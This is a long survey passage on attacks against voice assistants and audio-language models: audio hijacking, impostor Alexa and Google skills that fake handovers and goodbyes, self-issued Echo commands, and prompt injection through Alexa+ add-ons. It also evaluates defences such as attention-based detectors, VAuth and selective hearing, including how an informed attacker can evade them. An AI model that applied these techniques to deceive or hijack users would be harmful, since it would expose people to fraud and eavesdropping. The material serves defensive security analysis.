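The simplest defense was a warning in the prompt with two examples, one of a normal exchange and one of a hijacked one. On Voxtral-Mini, it reduced the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals, though it worked better against attacks aimed at refusals or phishing links. The recordings were not designed to get past the warning, so it might help even less against an attacker who expected it. Liu and colleagues had also found warnings weak against spoken commands. In AudioHijack, the altered audio also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the input, including the warning.

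The second defence had the model judge whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. It was better at spotting openly malicious replies, but almost never caught recordings that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, because a refusal is a recognisable answer to the request. If one request in a thousand were an attack, as in the CADV example, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

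The third defence hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much the probabilities of the next words changed. Carefully calculated sounds are often fragile, so a large change would suggest that the reply depended on some precise detail of the sound. At its best setting, this method would rank a random altered recording as more suspicious than a random clean one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a developer set it to miss attacks and flag clean recordings at equal rates, both rates would be at least 21%, which is far too high for everyday use.

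Hiding less of the audio worked better than hiding more. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence in the altered recording, which can remain even when part of the recording is hidden.

The researchers also tried WaveGuard, an older detector that distorts a recording slightly, for instance by filtering it, and checks whether the model's output changes. WaveGuard did little better than guessing. Filtering may remove added noise, but the echo runs through the whole recording and probably survives.

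Compression, which messaging apps and video sites apply to nearly everything people upload, often defeated earlier attacks on audio-language models. But Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, designed a different attack to survive compression, and it succeeded in 85.5% of tests on average at moderate quality settings.

### Inspecting the model's attention

The most successful detector looked at the mechanism that the attack exploits. As the model writes its reply, the detector compares how much attention goes to the recording with how much goes to the user's request:

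d = w(recording) − w(request)

A model computes attention in many places, so the detector gets a long list of these differences. A simple classifier then learns which patterns come from altered recordings.

The detector caught 93% of attacks (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of its alarms were real (a precision of 0.98). If half of the test recordings were altered, its false positive rate was about 1.9%. At that rate, if only one recording in a thousand were altered, about 5% of the alarms would be real, which is still far better than the self-review.

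Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and draws less attention to the recording. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. As a rough illustration, suppose that an attack works 90% of the time without the detector. The detector would cut that to about 6% for an attacker who doesn't know about it. An informed attacker might start from 80% but would still succeed about 25% of the time, roughly four times as often.

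That attacker only turned down one part of the method. A more determined attacker could test recordings on a copy of the detector and discard any that set it off. The researchers did not test this, so 0.69 may be too optimistic.

The detector also needs access to the model's attention weights, which exist only inside the model while it is running. A developer who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. Microsoft and Mistral could run such a detector on their own servers, as could anyone who runs a published model on their own computers. Microsoft's reply assigns the extra protection to developers, but most of them could use the detector only if Microsoft ran it for them or passed on its result.

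### Live voice chats

Everything in the published study starts with a digital recording. The researchers did not play one through a loudspeaker to a phone while its owner was talking to an assistant. A real room would add its own echo to the artificial one, and the microphone would add noise. Either might spoil the alteration.

The team told IEEE Spectrum about unpublished work on live voice chats, and no paper on it seems to have appeared since. In June 2026 the website of Lu, the co-author who leads the laboratory at Zhejiang University, did not list one. Without a paper, readers cannot assess the success rate or know whether the attack still needs the model's weights, how close the loudspeaker must be, or whether anyone listened for the alteration. Futurism opens its report with a scenario in which a background video takes over a smart speaker or phone. This may be possible, but the published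 experiments do not demonstrate it.

Work by other teams makes it more plausible. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) studied altered sounds that can make a model respond to a wake word or take a harmful action, such as changing a calendar event. They report that such attacks can affect other people when the sound travels through the air. The models they studied include Qwen2-Audio, one of the 13 models that AudioHijack hijacked. They also found that noise played while a user talks to the model can make its answers considerably worse.

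*GhostPrefix* (October 2026) studies the setting closest to an open session. While somebody is using a speech recogniser, the attacker uses a nearby loudspeaker to play a short sound that resembles background noise, and doesn't have to time it to the user's words. The same sound could be in the audio track of an ordinary video. But the attack targets the recogniser, changing or garbling the transcript that a language model later receives, so it is more relevant to assistants that still transcribe speech first than to the audio-language models that Chen and colleagues attacked.

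## Impostor skills on Alexa and Google Assistant

The attacks described so far reach the assistant from outside, as a voice, a message or a recording. On the smart speakers of the late 2010s, an attacker could also publish software that took over part of the session and answered the user in the assistant's own voice. Two groups of researchers studied this before Alexa and Google Assistant ran on language models, and companies have since blocked much of what they found. But one group also exposed people to an Echo under attack in their own homes, and recorded what they noticed and how they explained it.

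### How a skill took over the conversation

A skill is a voice app that an outside developer writes for Alexa. A bank's skill might read out an account balance. Google called its equivalents actions. *Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019) counted 23,758 skills for Alexa and 1,001 for Google Assistant in November 2017.

*SkillFence* (2022) explains that Alexa enabled a skill automatically when somebody asked for it by name, so users did not have to install it. The skill's program ran on the developer's server. Amazon transcribed what the user said, sent the text to that server, and read the server's reply aloud. Amazon reviewed each skill before publication, but the developer could change the program afterwards.

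Alexa ran only one skill at a time and passed it nearly everything the user said, including requests meant for Alexa itself. It even passed on "stop" and "cancel", so that the skill could shut itself down. Only "exit" made Alexa force the skill to close. Amazon therefore relied on every developer to make the skill close when the user said "stop" or "cancel".

An attacker first had to get people to open the malicious skill. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving it a name that sounded like a popular skill's name or added a word to it. Alexa picked the skill with the longest matching name, so "open Capital One please" could open an impostor called Capital One Please. The researchers tried adding "please" to the names of ten skills on each assistant, and it worked for all ten on Alexa. On Google Assistant it worked for none until they misspelled "please" in the impostors' names, and then it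 worked for all ten.

### Fake handovers and fake goodbyes

Once the malicious skill was running, the attacker could use what Zhang and colleagues call voice masquerading. Alexa could not switch skills in the middle of a conversation, so if the user asked it to open their bank's skill, the request went to the malicious skill, which could greet the user as the bank and ask for account details.

Google Assistant had some protection against impostor skills because it announced each new skill with a set phrase, a short sound and a distinctive accent. The researchers recorded the announcement and played it from their own skill, and participants in their study could not tell that it was fake.

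The attacker could also fake the end of the session. When the user said "stop", the skill replied "Goodbye" and then played silence instead of closing. Even if nobody spoke, the skill could keep running for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant, and it could run indefinitely if the device kept picking up speech. During this time, the attacker received a transcript of what the device heard and could answer the next request while posing as Alexa.

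Voice masquerading tricks users into believing that a stranger's software is the assistant, whereas in concurrent injection the assistant accepts a stranger's commands as the user's. Checking the user's voice does not help against masquerading, because the user really is the one speaking.

### What users believed about skills

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 105 Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners. About a quarter had tried to open one skill while using another, and about half had tried to change the volume by voice while a skill was running. The assistants supported neither action, so many users were wrong about which program was receiving their commands.

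Users also had unreliable ways of telling when a skill had closed. Among Echo owners, 52% relied mainly on silence and 23% on a goodbye, both of which a skill could fake. Only 25% relied on the light, which a skill could not turn off while it was running, compared with 18% of Google Home owners. To close a skill, 91% of Alexa users said "stop" and only 14% said "exit", the one command in the study that a malicious skill could not intercept.

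People can misremember their habits in a survey, so the researchers also recorded real use. They published four sleep-sound skills on Amazon's market with names close to that of a popular skill, plus a fifth with an unrelated name for comparison. The skills did only what they advertised. Of 9,582 requests, 52 asked for a different skill and 485 tried to close the current one with a command that Alexa passed to it. About one request in 18 would therefore have given an attacker a chance to pretend to switch skills or close. The paper's introduction gives a larger total, 21,308 commands in a month, and does not explain the difference.

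Some users asked the sleep-sound skills for the time, the news or the weather in a particular town, and some cursed Alexa when it repeatedly failed to switch skills. One said "I'm home." An attacker could learn from such remarks where someone lives and when they are home, without asking. The researchers' skills did not impersonate anyone, so the test shows how often the opportunity arises, not how many people would have given an impostor their bank details.

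### Detecting an impostor

The researchers built a detector that Amazon or Google could run between the user and the skill. One part checks what the skill says, and the other checks what the user says.

The skill response checker looks for replies that sound like the platform itself. It keeps a set of phrases that only Alexa or Google Assistant should use. A neural network turns each phrase and each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The checker then compares these lists by cosine similarity, as CADV does with voices, and treats a reply that scores above 0.8 as suspicious. The researchers chose this threshold because the highest score for a legitimate reply was 0.79 and the lowest for a reworded platform phrase was 0.83.

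The user intention classifier judges whether the user is trying to leave the skill or talk to the assistant. The wording of a request may be ambiguous. For example, someone using a sleep-sound skill who says "play thunderstorm sounds" may want a different sound or a different skill called Thunderstorm Sounds. The classifier therefore compares the request with known system commands and with the skill's last reply and published description. It also checks whether the request contains the name of another skill.

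| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Intention classifier on 2,200 requests, half of them attempts to leave the skill | Precision 96.5%, recall 95.2% |
| Whole detector on 25 attacks that the researchers constructed | Detected all 25 |
| Detector on 9,582 real requests | Flagged 341 attempts to leave, of which 326 were genuine |

The first result probably overstates the detector's performance slightly. Real attempts to leave were rare, so the researchers added standard requests to open a skill, which are likely to be easier to recognise than what people say when they are confused. The two experts who labelled the real conversations also agreed only moderately about what users meant. The 25 constructed attacks are too few to show much about reliability, since a detector that missed one attack in twenty would still have about a 28% chance of catching all 25.

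The test on real requests is the most useful. The detector raised 15 false alarms among more than 9,000 other requests, or about 0.16%, a far lower rate than CADV's in a park. The researchers could not calculate how many attempts it missed, because nobody had labelled the full set.

Most skills are honest, so even a correct alarm usually means that the user is confused rather than under attack. This matters less than it did for CADV, because the assistant can respond by reminding the user that they are still talking to the sleep-sound skill, which is true and useful whether or not the skill is malicious. The assistant could also do what the user asked and close the skill, which would leave the attacker nothing to fake.

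The response checker is easier to get around. An attacker who knows how it works can try different wordings until one scores below 0.8 and still sounds like Alexa to a person. The researchers set the threshold using paraphrases from a computer program that was not designed to avoid detection, and they acknowledge that attackers might adapt.

### An Echo that obeyed itself

A masquerading skill still needed someone to open it. *Alexa Versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that the Echo could open one itself, because it obeyed commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker could play the commands through a malicious radio skill. An attacker who had briefly been near the Echo could also pair a phone with it over Bluetooth and play the commands from the phone. Pairing took about 25 seconds and needed no PIN.

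Using their own accounts, the researchers made the Echo turn off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, call a phone number in 11 of 15, change a calendar in 8 of 9 and buy something in all 5. These rates depended on a second flaw, which stopped the Echo from lowering its volume when it detected its wake word.

Alexa asked for confirmation before calls and purchases, and sometimes before other actions. The researchers got past this by making the Echo play a "yes" a few seconds later. The Gemini attack still required the user to say "yes".

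The attacker could then open a skill called Mask Attack, which sat between the user and Alexa. A flaw in Amazon's limit on silent pauses let the skill run silently for more than an hour. When the user asked something, the skill sent the words to the attacker's server. The server asked the real Alexa the same question and sent back the answer, which the skill read aloud about five seconds later.

A user who asked for tomorrow's weather would get the right forecast in the usual voice, with no failed request to raise suspicion. The attacker logged every request and could change an answer or ask for a PIN. The disguise was weaker for personal requests. For example, Mask Attack could not normally read the user's shopping list, so it would give a plausible but wrong answer.

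### What six people noticed at home

Esposito and colleagues tested the attack in three households. Each had two participants, all from Italy, with the youngest aged 18 to 20 and the oldest 71 to 75 (Esposito, 2023, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*). The researchers replaced each household's Echo with their own, put it in the same place, and said they were running usability tests, without mentioning an attack.

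| What happened | What participants noticed | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The Echo played a command and answered it while they were in the same room or the next one | They heard both, except for one person behind a closed door who heard a voice but no words | That person thought somebody was talking outside the window |
| The Echo did the same while they were farther away | Nobody heard the command or the reply | One person thought that Alexa had said something |
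| The Echo announced a new Bluetooth connection | Three worked out that a device had connected | Nobody thought it was malicious |
| Mask Attack answered slowly and sometimes wrongly | All six noticed both problems | A bug |
| The Echo's light kept blinking during Mask Attack | One person noticed it after a wrong answer | It seemed safer to restart the device |

The other five either did not notice the blinking light or thought it was normal. Esposito and colleagues do not say how many fell into each group. All five kept using the Echo until the researchers ended the test. Mask Attack intercepted all 41 of the participants' requests.

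The participants heard and attended well enough to perceive the signs but, in Endsley's terms, failed to comprehend them. The laboratory study of the Doubao phone could not have shown this, because its volunteers judged the injected sounds and not the phone's behaviour. Here, people were using a device while it misbehaved, and they had a reasonable explanation. The person who restarted the Echo said that Alexa often gave weird replies, and the others felt the same.

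It is unclear whether even that person suspected an attack. According to the paper's summary, they perceived the behaviour as malicious, but according to the main text, all the participants blamed a bug and this one restarted the device as a precaution. Restarting would still have disconnected the attacker, so people may be able to protect themselves without understanding what is wrong, if something looks odd enough.

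The light was the only sign in this test that the attacker could not disguise. The Echo blinked because Alexa was technically still speaking, although its output was only a long pause. But most owners in Zhang and colleagues' survey did not rely on the light, and most people in these households ignored it. In a separate survey of 18 Echo owners, including the six participants, only 27% knew that a green light means a phone call is in progress.

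During the Bluetooth test, one participant asked Alexa what had happened and whether it was connected to something, but Alexa did not reveal the connection. This seems easy to fix, since the Echo had just announced the connection. The fix would not have helped against Mask Attack, though, because the skill would have received the question and the attacker could have chosen the answer. Checking with a physical button or a message in the phone app would be safer, because a skill cannot intercept a button press or stop the user from looking at the phone.

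Six people are too few to estimate how often users would react. One restart among six is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 64%, and people who live together may also react alike. Esposito did the study during the coronavirus pandemic and could recruit only people who knew him. They probably trusted him more than they would trust a stranger, and they could easily explain away odd behaviour because the device was a researcher's test device. They may also have been more attentive than usual because they knew he was observing them. Esposito doubts that people would leave a stranger alone with their Echo for 25 seconds, and suggests repeating the study with ten, twenty or more households.

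The signs of an attack in the test were also mild. A slow answer is poor evidence of an attack, and an attacker could remove much of the delay by storing answers to common questions. No participant found a door unexpectedly unlocked or heard Alexa confirm a purchase they had not made. The study shows that people can notice a fault, talk about it and keep using the device, but it does not show that they would explain away something more alarming.

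### What Amazon and Google changed

Zhang and colleagues reported voice masquerading to both companies in February 2018, and both acknowledged the problem. Three months later, Amazon had started to detect the empty recordings that kept a skill silently open. According to the researchers, Amazon still could not stop skills from using confusing names. Google already rejected exact duplicates of a name but not similar ones. In June 2023, Google shut down Google Assistant's third-party conversational actions, which the attack had depended on. That was five years after the report, so the attack was probably not the main reason.

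There is little evidence of how often criminals used these methods. Esposito and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 90,000 Alexa skills by Lentzsch and colleagues, who found no systematic use of confusing names to hijack requests. Voice masquerading is harder to search for, because the code that would reveal it runs on the developer's server, where neither Amazon nor outside researchers can inspect it.

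Amazon learned of the self-issued commands in January 2021 and rated the problem medium severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later rated it critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10. Between December 2021 and January 2022, Amazon blocked the route through radio skills and fixed the flaw that allowed an hour of silence. Esposito wrote in May 2023 that Amazon had not yet properly dealt with the Bluetooth route.

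One remedy is for a device to ignore commands it plays itself. A stricter one is to reject every command from a loudspeaker, but Esposito points out that this would shut out people who cannot speak and use a synthetic voice to control their devices. He proposes letting users choose how much artificial speech to accept. One setting would block only self-issued commands, which he built a neural network to recognise.

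### Add-ons for Alexa+

Amazon's *Alexa+ Developer Docs Home* (2026) describes two ways to build an add-on, a new kind of third-party extension for Alexa+. A developer can fit a service into a category Amazon has defined, such as restaurant reservations, or connect a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to outside tools.

An add-on has much less control over the conversation than a skill did. According to Amazon's *Design Guide*, Alexa+ decides where to send a request, speaks the replies and keeps the conversation going. The developer supplies the data, the tool's logic and, optionally, something to show on a screen. If the system works as Amazon describes, a fake goodbye should fail, because Alexa+ handles the user's "stop" and the add-on cannot hold the microphone open.

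But an add-on can still influence what Alexa+ says. A malicious one could return data that contains instructions for the language model, much as SafeBreach did with notifications. An add-on can also cause Alexa+ to ask the user questions. Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle* explains that when an add-on's server requests missing details, Alexa+ looks for them in the context it already has and asks the user if they aren't there. The user hears the question from Alexa and may not realise that another company requested the answer.

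Amazon's *Policy Requirements* bans add-ons from collecting private personal information by voice and from requesting information unrelated to their purpose. A purchase of more than $100 through a shopping add-on needs a spoken confirmation, a four-digit spoken code and a written confirmation. The written confirmation is probably the most useful against an impostor because it reaches the user outside the conversation. Mask Attack could have asked the user for the code. The rules explicitly require protection against prompt injection only for add-ons with social features or content from users, although any add-on that returns text could carry an injected instruction.

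Amazon certifies add-ons before publication and suspends those that later fall below its standards, according to its *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* (2026). Alexa+ updates its information about an add-on's tools only when the developer deploys a new version, so a developer cannot quietly change the tools' descriptions. As with skills, however, the data still come from the developer's server, and a review cannot establish what that server will return afterward.

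For now, the stronger protection may be that few people can publish an add-on. In July 2026, Amazon's *Create a Category Add-on Using an AI Coding Agent* told developers that Amazon had to approve their accounts for the programme first. This requirement keeps out most anonymous attackers, but it will offer less protection if Amazon opens the programme to everyone.

Older skills may pose a bigger risk than add-ons. An Amazon spokesperson told the technology newsletter Lowpass that Alexa+ would support the vast majority of the original skills that customers use. If those skills still receive the user's words and supply Alexa's replies, a malicious one could still fake a handover to a bank's skill.

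## Checking who is speaking throughout the session: VAuth and selective hearing

Assistants that check the user's identity often do so only when the session opens, as the Doubao phone does with a fingerprint. They then trust every later command without checking who gave it. This works fairly well on a touchscreen, because a person who has just unlocked a phone usually keeps hold of it. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) points out that it fails for voice, because anyone within earshot can speak into the session once the owner has opened it.

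VAuth checks every command against vibrations in the user's body. More recent methods use software alone to identify which speech the assistant should follow.

### Three separate questions

An assistant needs to know whose voice it is hearing, whether that person is talking to it, and whether that person may order this particular action. Wang and colleagues write this as two steps. For a sound x in a context c, the assistant estimates the speaker s and the addressee d, and then applies its permission rules P to the requested action u:

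(s, d) = G(x, c)

a = P(s, d, u, c)

The result a is 1 if the assistant may act and 0 if it may not. Security fails when the assistant computes a = 1 but the true speaker and addressee would give a = 0.

Suppose a woman is cooking while her assistant listens. If she tells her son that they should turn the oven off soon, the voice is hers, but she isn't talking to the assistant. If her son asks the assistant to order a video game, he is talking to it, and it may recognize his voice, but his mother may not let him buy things. If a guest asks for more light, the assistant won't recognize the voice, but the request is acceptable. A stranger who plays "unlock the front door" through the window is addressing the assistant, so a check on the addressee would let the command through.

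### How VAuth works

VAuth uses an accelerometer, a small motion sensor, in a pair of glasses, an earbud or a necklace. Speech makes the face, throat and breastbone vibrate. The sensor records the vibrations while the assistant's microphone records the sound, and VAuth compares the two signals:

1. It filters slow body movements and sudden spikes out of the sensor's signal, brings both signals to the same sampling rate and volume, and shifts them until they line up.
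2. It finds the moments when the body was vibrating and silences the microphone recording everywhere else. This removes whatever other people said while the user was quiet.
3. It examines the remaining segments one at a time. It discards any that are shorter than 20 milliseconds (about the shortest speech sound), lack the regular pulses of vibrating vocal folds, or have a pitch outside the range of 80 to 333 hertz. It also discards a segment if the pulses in the two signals differ by more than 25%.
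4. It measures how similar the two signals are within each surviving segment, and discards segments that barely resemble each other.
5. A classifier compares what is left and accepts or rejects the command. If it accepts, the assistant receives only the cleaned recording.

The similarity measure is the normalised correlation between the vibration f(t) and the sound g(t):

h = Σ f(t) · g(t) / √(Σ f(t)² · Σ g(t)²)

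It is 1 when the signals have the same shape and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Feng and colleagues set the cut-off for a segment at 0.25 in their description of the method but at 0.4 in their security analysis, without explaining the difference.

In one VAuth example, a man says "cup" and "luck" while wearing the sensor on his breastbone, and a laptop half a metre away records him. The sensor picks up four bursts of vibration, but only two of them are words. The raw signals from the sensor and the laptop show no similarity, because the sensor rubbing against his skin produces a spike much larger than the rest of its signal. After VAuth removes the two bursts that aren't words, the words match in both recordings.

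VAuth checks each segment separately. If it compared only whole recordings, an attacker could add a short command to a long genuine one, and the genuine part would keep the overall similarity high.

Short commands are the easiest to match by accident. Feng and colleagues show that the chance of a false match for a command with n speech sounds is at most

e^(−2n(t − μ)²)

where t is the similarity that VAuth requires and μ is the average similarity of sounds that don't belong together. If t exceeds μ by 0.3, an invented figure, the limit is about 17% for ten sounds and 0.5% for thirty. The true rates can be far lower, but the formula shows how quickly extra words help.

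### Tests of VAuth

Feng and colleagues had 18 people speak 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions, while standing still and while jogging. VAuth accepted more than 97% of genuine commands on average. It accepted fewer from two quiet speakers wearing the necklace, but did better when they jogged, perhaps because they raised their voices. Although the classifier was trained on one person's English, it also worked for one speaker each of Arabic, Chinese and Persian. In these language tests, it did poorly only when a Korean speaker wore the glasses.

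The researchers also compared each person's vibrations with the same person's recordings of other commands, and VAuth wrongly accepted 0.09% of these pairs. They call this the false positive rate, but CADV's false positives are harmless requests that it blocked. The equivalent for VAuth is the share of genuine commands that it rejected, which was just under 3%. At that rate, somebody who makes ten requests a day would have to repeat about two a week.

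The check delayed accepted commands by 364 milliseconds on average. Most people would barely notice this delay, even though the prototype sent both signals to a remote server running unoptimised code.

Feng and colleagues tested three kinds of attack:

- **Disguised commands.** They rebuilt the participants' commands from the features that speech recognisers rely on, much as an attacker does to make speech that a machine understands and a person doesn't. In 99% of 3,240 comparisons, the rebuilt sound didn't match even the vibrations of the command it came from.
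- **Replay and impersonation.** VAuth told apart different commands from one person and the same sounds from different people. An attacker who plays a recording of the user therefore gains little, because the user's body isn't making those sounds at that moment.
- **Very loud sound.** Noise at 90 decibels could shake the sensor directly, but only from within 30 centimetres. At 82 decibels the limit was 5 centimetres.

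These tests compared one clean recording with another. In concurrent injection the voices overlap, but VAuth keeps or discards each segment whole. If the injected speech is much quieter than the user's, the mixture may still match the vibrations closely enough to pass, along with the attacker's command. If it is louder, VAuth should discard the whole segment, including the user's words. Feng and colleagues intended the pitch comparison to catch such interference, and they argue that an attacker cannot inject a command even while the user is speaking. But their mathematical model treats the attacker's speech as separate segments, so it doesn't establish what happens when the voices overlap. A test with Liu and colleagues' recordings would provide better evidence than the proof.

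VAuth would not have prevented the Gemini attack either, because the driver really did say "yes".

### The cost of wearing a sensor

The prototype's battery would last about a week. The bigger drawback is that the user has to wear a device that touches the skin.

Feng and colleagues surveyed 952 Americans who had used voice assistants. About 70% were willing to wear at least one version. Earbuds were the most popular at 48%, followed by glasses at 38% and the necklace at 35%, and people preferred whatever they already wore. These answers are probably optimistic. At the start of the survey, 86% thought that voice assistants were secure, and the researchers described the attacks before asking about the sensor. It is also much easier to agree to wear a necklace in a questionnaire than to wear one every day.

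VAuth suits a phone whose owner already wears earbuds, but it is a poor fit for a kitchen speaker because everyone in the household, including guests, would need a sensor. Feng and colleagues suggest letting harmless requests through without a sensor match. A guest could then set a timer, but still couldn't open the garage, even with a good reason.

### Detecting speech that addresses the assistant

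Software that checks whether people are talking to the assistant exists mainly for convenience. *Improving Device Directedness Classification of Utterances with Semantic Lexical Features* (2020) explains that follow-up listening made this check necessary because the open microphone also picks up the television and the rest of the family.

*Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues at Apple, 2024) uses the previous request to interpret the next one. "Turn it up a bit" is ambiguous by itself but makes sense after "play music". The system transcribes both utterances and gives them to a language model with an added classifier. For the follow-up, the model receives the speech recogniser's eight most likely transcripts, with a confidence score for each, because a single transcript may be wrong.

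The system was trained and tested on about 245,000 pairs of utterances from 1,300 people, who used an assistant while solving tasks such as crosswords together. When set to reject 10% of genuine follow-ups, it accepted 4.8% of the speech that wasn't for the assistant, compared with 8.3% when it wasn't given the previous request. Only about one utterance in five in these conversations was for the assistant, so even with the previous request, roughly one in six of the utterances it accepted would be a mistake.

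*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides on the device, before transcription, whether speech is addressed to it. The system uses several microphones to suppress sound from the side, scores how much the speech sounds like somebody addressing a machine, and then adjusts the score according to the recent conversation. Using sound alone, it recognised 83% of speech addressed to the device, and 89% of the speech it let through was meant for the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 93% and 97%. Without the recent conversation, a score combining the two measures fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The researchers work for Attention Labs, which developed the system, and tested it on their own recordings, chosen to include many ambiguous remarks.

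Both systems should reduce accidental responses, but neither offers much protection against an attacker, since an injected command is addressed to the assistant. Using context may even help the attacker, because a command that continues the user's task looks more like a genuine follow-up. An attacker's speech might still sound different from the way people normally talk to a device, especially if it is whispered or distorted, but Kim and colleagues didn't test disguised commands.

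The benchmark by Zhang, Hu and Sun also shows that a model can be reasonably good at one of the three questions and poor at another. Besides the bystander tests, it includes 223 recordings of people talking to themselves, in which something that sounds like a command is actually a regret, a quotation or a joke. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly did nothing in 68.6% of these, although it rarely stayed silent when a bystander gave the command. Qwen3-Omni, by contrast, ignored most of the bystander's commands after training, but its score on people talking to themselves rose only from 50% to 52%. A single figure for "knowing when to act" could therefore hide a serious weakness.

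### Training a model to follow one speaker

Audio-language models can also learn to focus on the main speaker. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this selective hearing in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*. They wanted to stop a model from revealing what people nearby had said, not to stop it from obeying them.

The SH-Bench benchmark has 200 test recordings, each with a main speaker and a quieter bystander. Pairs of volunteers recorded half of them from scripts set in places such as a coffee shop, a gym and a waiting room. The other half are mixes of speech from real meetings. Each recording comes with five questions about each speaker, and every question has five answer choices, including "I don't know".

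The model answers every question twice. In general mode it should answer correctly whoever the question concerns. In selective mode it receives a description of the main speaker and an instruction to ignore everyone else, so the right answer to any question about the bystander is "I don't know". The researchers combine the four accuracies A₁ to A₄, one for each speaker in each mode, into a harmonic mean:

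selective efficacy = 4 / (1/A₁ + 1/A₂ + 1/A₃ + 1/A₄)

One bad score pulls this down sharply, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer anything.

| Model | Main speaker, selective mode | Bystander, general mode | Bystander, selective mode | Selective efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama-Omni2 14B | 32.9% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 34.0% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 93.7% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 56.1% |
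| Step-Audio-2-mini after training | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 95.5% | 48.2% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B after training | 92.7% | 82.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |

The combined score is useful for judging models like Llama-Omni2, which appears to protect bystanders well, but mostly because it outputs "I don't know" in response to nearly everything. A system that separated the voices and transcribed the main one before passing the text to GPT-4o scored only 49.1% on bystanders in selective mode.

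The training method, Bystander Privacy Fine-Tuning, uses 3,768 more mixtures of meeting speech and about 75,000 questions. Each question comes with two instructions, one to answer normally and one to refuse if the question concerns the bystander. The large improvement carried over to the volunteers' recordings, even though all the training mixtures were artificial. The trained models also refused 92% and 96% of questions about the bystander that were not multiple choice.

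It is much less certain that this would stop an injected command. SH-Bench tests what a model says, and a model that refuses to repeat a stranger's words could still act on them. Training also made the models better at understanding bystanders, as the general-mode column shows. When the researchers removed "I don't know" from the options, the trained Qwen model still picked the correct answer about the bystander 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model still processes the bystander's words but has been trained to withhold them, so an attacker who gets around the instruction would have a model that understands strangers' speech better than it did before training.

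The models may also have learned to follow the loudest voice. In the training mixtures, the bystander was always 10 decibels quieter and spoke for less than a minute, while the main speaker talked for most of the recording. An attacker close to the phone wouldn't fit that pattern. Zhang, Hu and Sun found a similar shortcut in the model they trained, which ignored 60% of the user's commands when they sounded far away. Their rules counted this as correct, but a user calling from across the kitchen might want the command obeyed. When they made the whole recording sound distant instead of just the command, the model ignored only about 6%, so it wasn't detecting distance reliably.

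Models may also rely on wording instead of sound to detect a second speaker. In *Still Between Us?*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied third parties who interrupt a request. If one person asks whether to order the new pasta and another says to get the usual, current models often treat this as one person changing their mind. Training on such interruptions helped, but the model tended to recognise them by their wording. The researchers therefore added recordings in which a single voice spoke the same words, so that only the sound could reveal a second person. A model that relies on wording may miss an injected command, because an attacker can choose words that continue the user's sentence smoothly.

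Lee and colleagues don't want an assistant to ignore everyone else, though. If a friend points out that the restaurant is closed, the assistant should take that into account. It can use the friend's information without following the friend's commands, but the model has to distinguish between them.

### Voice recognition in commercial assistants

Google and Amazon let users enrol their voices, mainly for personalisation. Google describes Voice Match as a way to tell people apart, give them more personal responses and recognise them better in noise. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, someone who has not enrolled can still ask for music, which then plays from the account of the first person who enrolled.

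Personal results such as email require an enrolled voice, but anyone can use much of the device. In its instructions, Google doesn't give an error rate for Voice Match. It also doesn't explain whether a follow-up gets its own voice check or relies on the one for the wake word, which is the most important detail in an open session.

Amazon uses voice IDs for features such as personal messages and calendars. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* describes a setting that lets only recognised household members place orders. The account holder chooses these members, so the setting checks both the speaker's voice and whether that person is allowed to order. It doesn't cover Kindle books, videos, skills or Amazon Pay transactions.

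The table shows which of the three questions each method answers.

| Method | Whose voice is it? | Is it addressing the assistant? | May this person order this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAuth | Yes, if the owner wears the sensor | No | No |
| Rudovic and colleagues' detector | No | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' detector | No | Yes | No |
| Bystander Privacy Fine-Tuning | Picks out the main speaker, whoever that is | No | No |
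| Google Voice Match | Yes, for enrolled voices | No | Only for personal results |
| Alexa voice ID for purchases | Yes, for enrolled voices | No | Only for some purchases |

### Recorded and cloned voices

The main objection to recognising people by voice is that voices are easy to copy. Feng and colleagues got past the voice check in Google Now, an earlier Google assistant, within five attempts by imitating the owner, even when the imitator was of a different gender. Recordings and synthetic voices make this easier because the attacker doesn't have to be good at imitating voices.

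Google has acknowledged that its voice recognition might accept the wrong person. It once let people unlock an Android phone by voice, with a warning that a similar voice or a recording might also work, as 9to5Google reports. It later removed the feature from all Android devices, according to Android Authority, but kept voice recognition for personal results such as email and calendar entries. Google warns that someone with a similar voice might still be able to see the user's calendar or send an email. Limiting what a weak check can unlock and warning users about it is sensible, but an email sent in somebody's name can still do a lot of damage.

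Of the three kinds of defence that Wang and colleagues describe in their October 2026 survey, one makes a person's voice harder to clone and another marks synthetic speech so that software can identify it later. Neither helps much against replay, because a recording of the user is genuine human speech with no mark. An attacker could also clone the voice with a tool that adds no mark.

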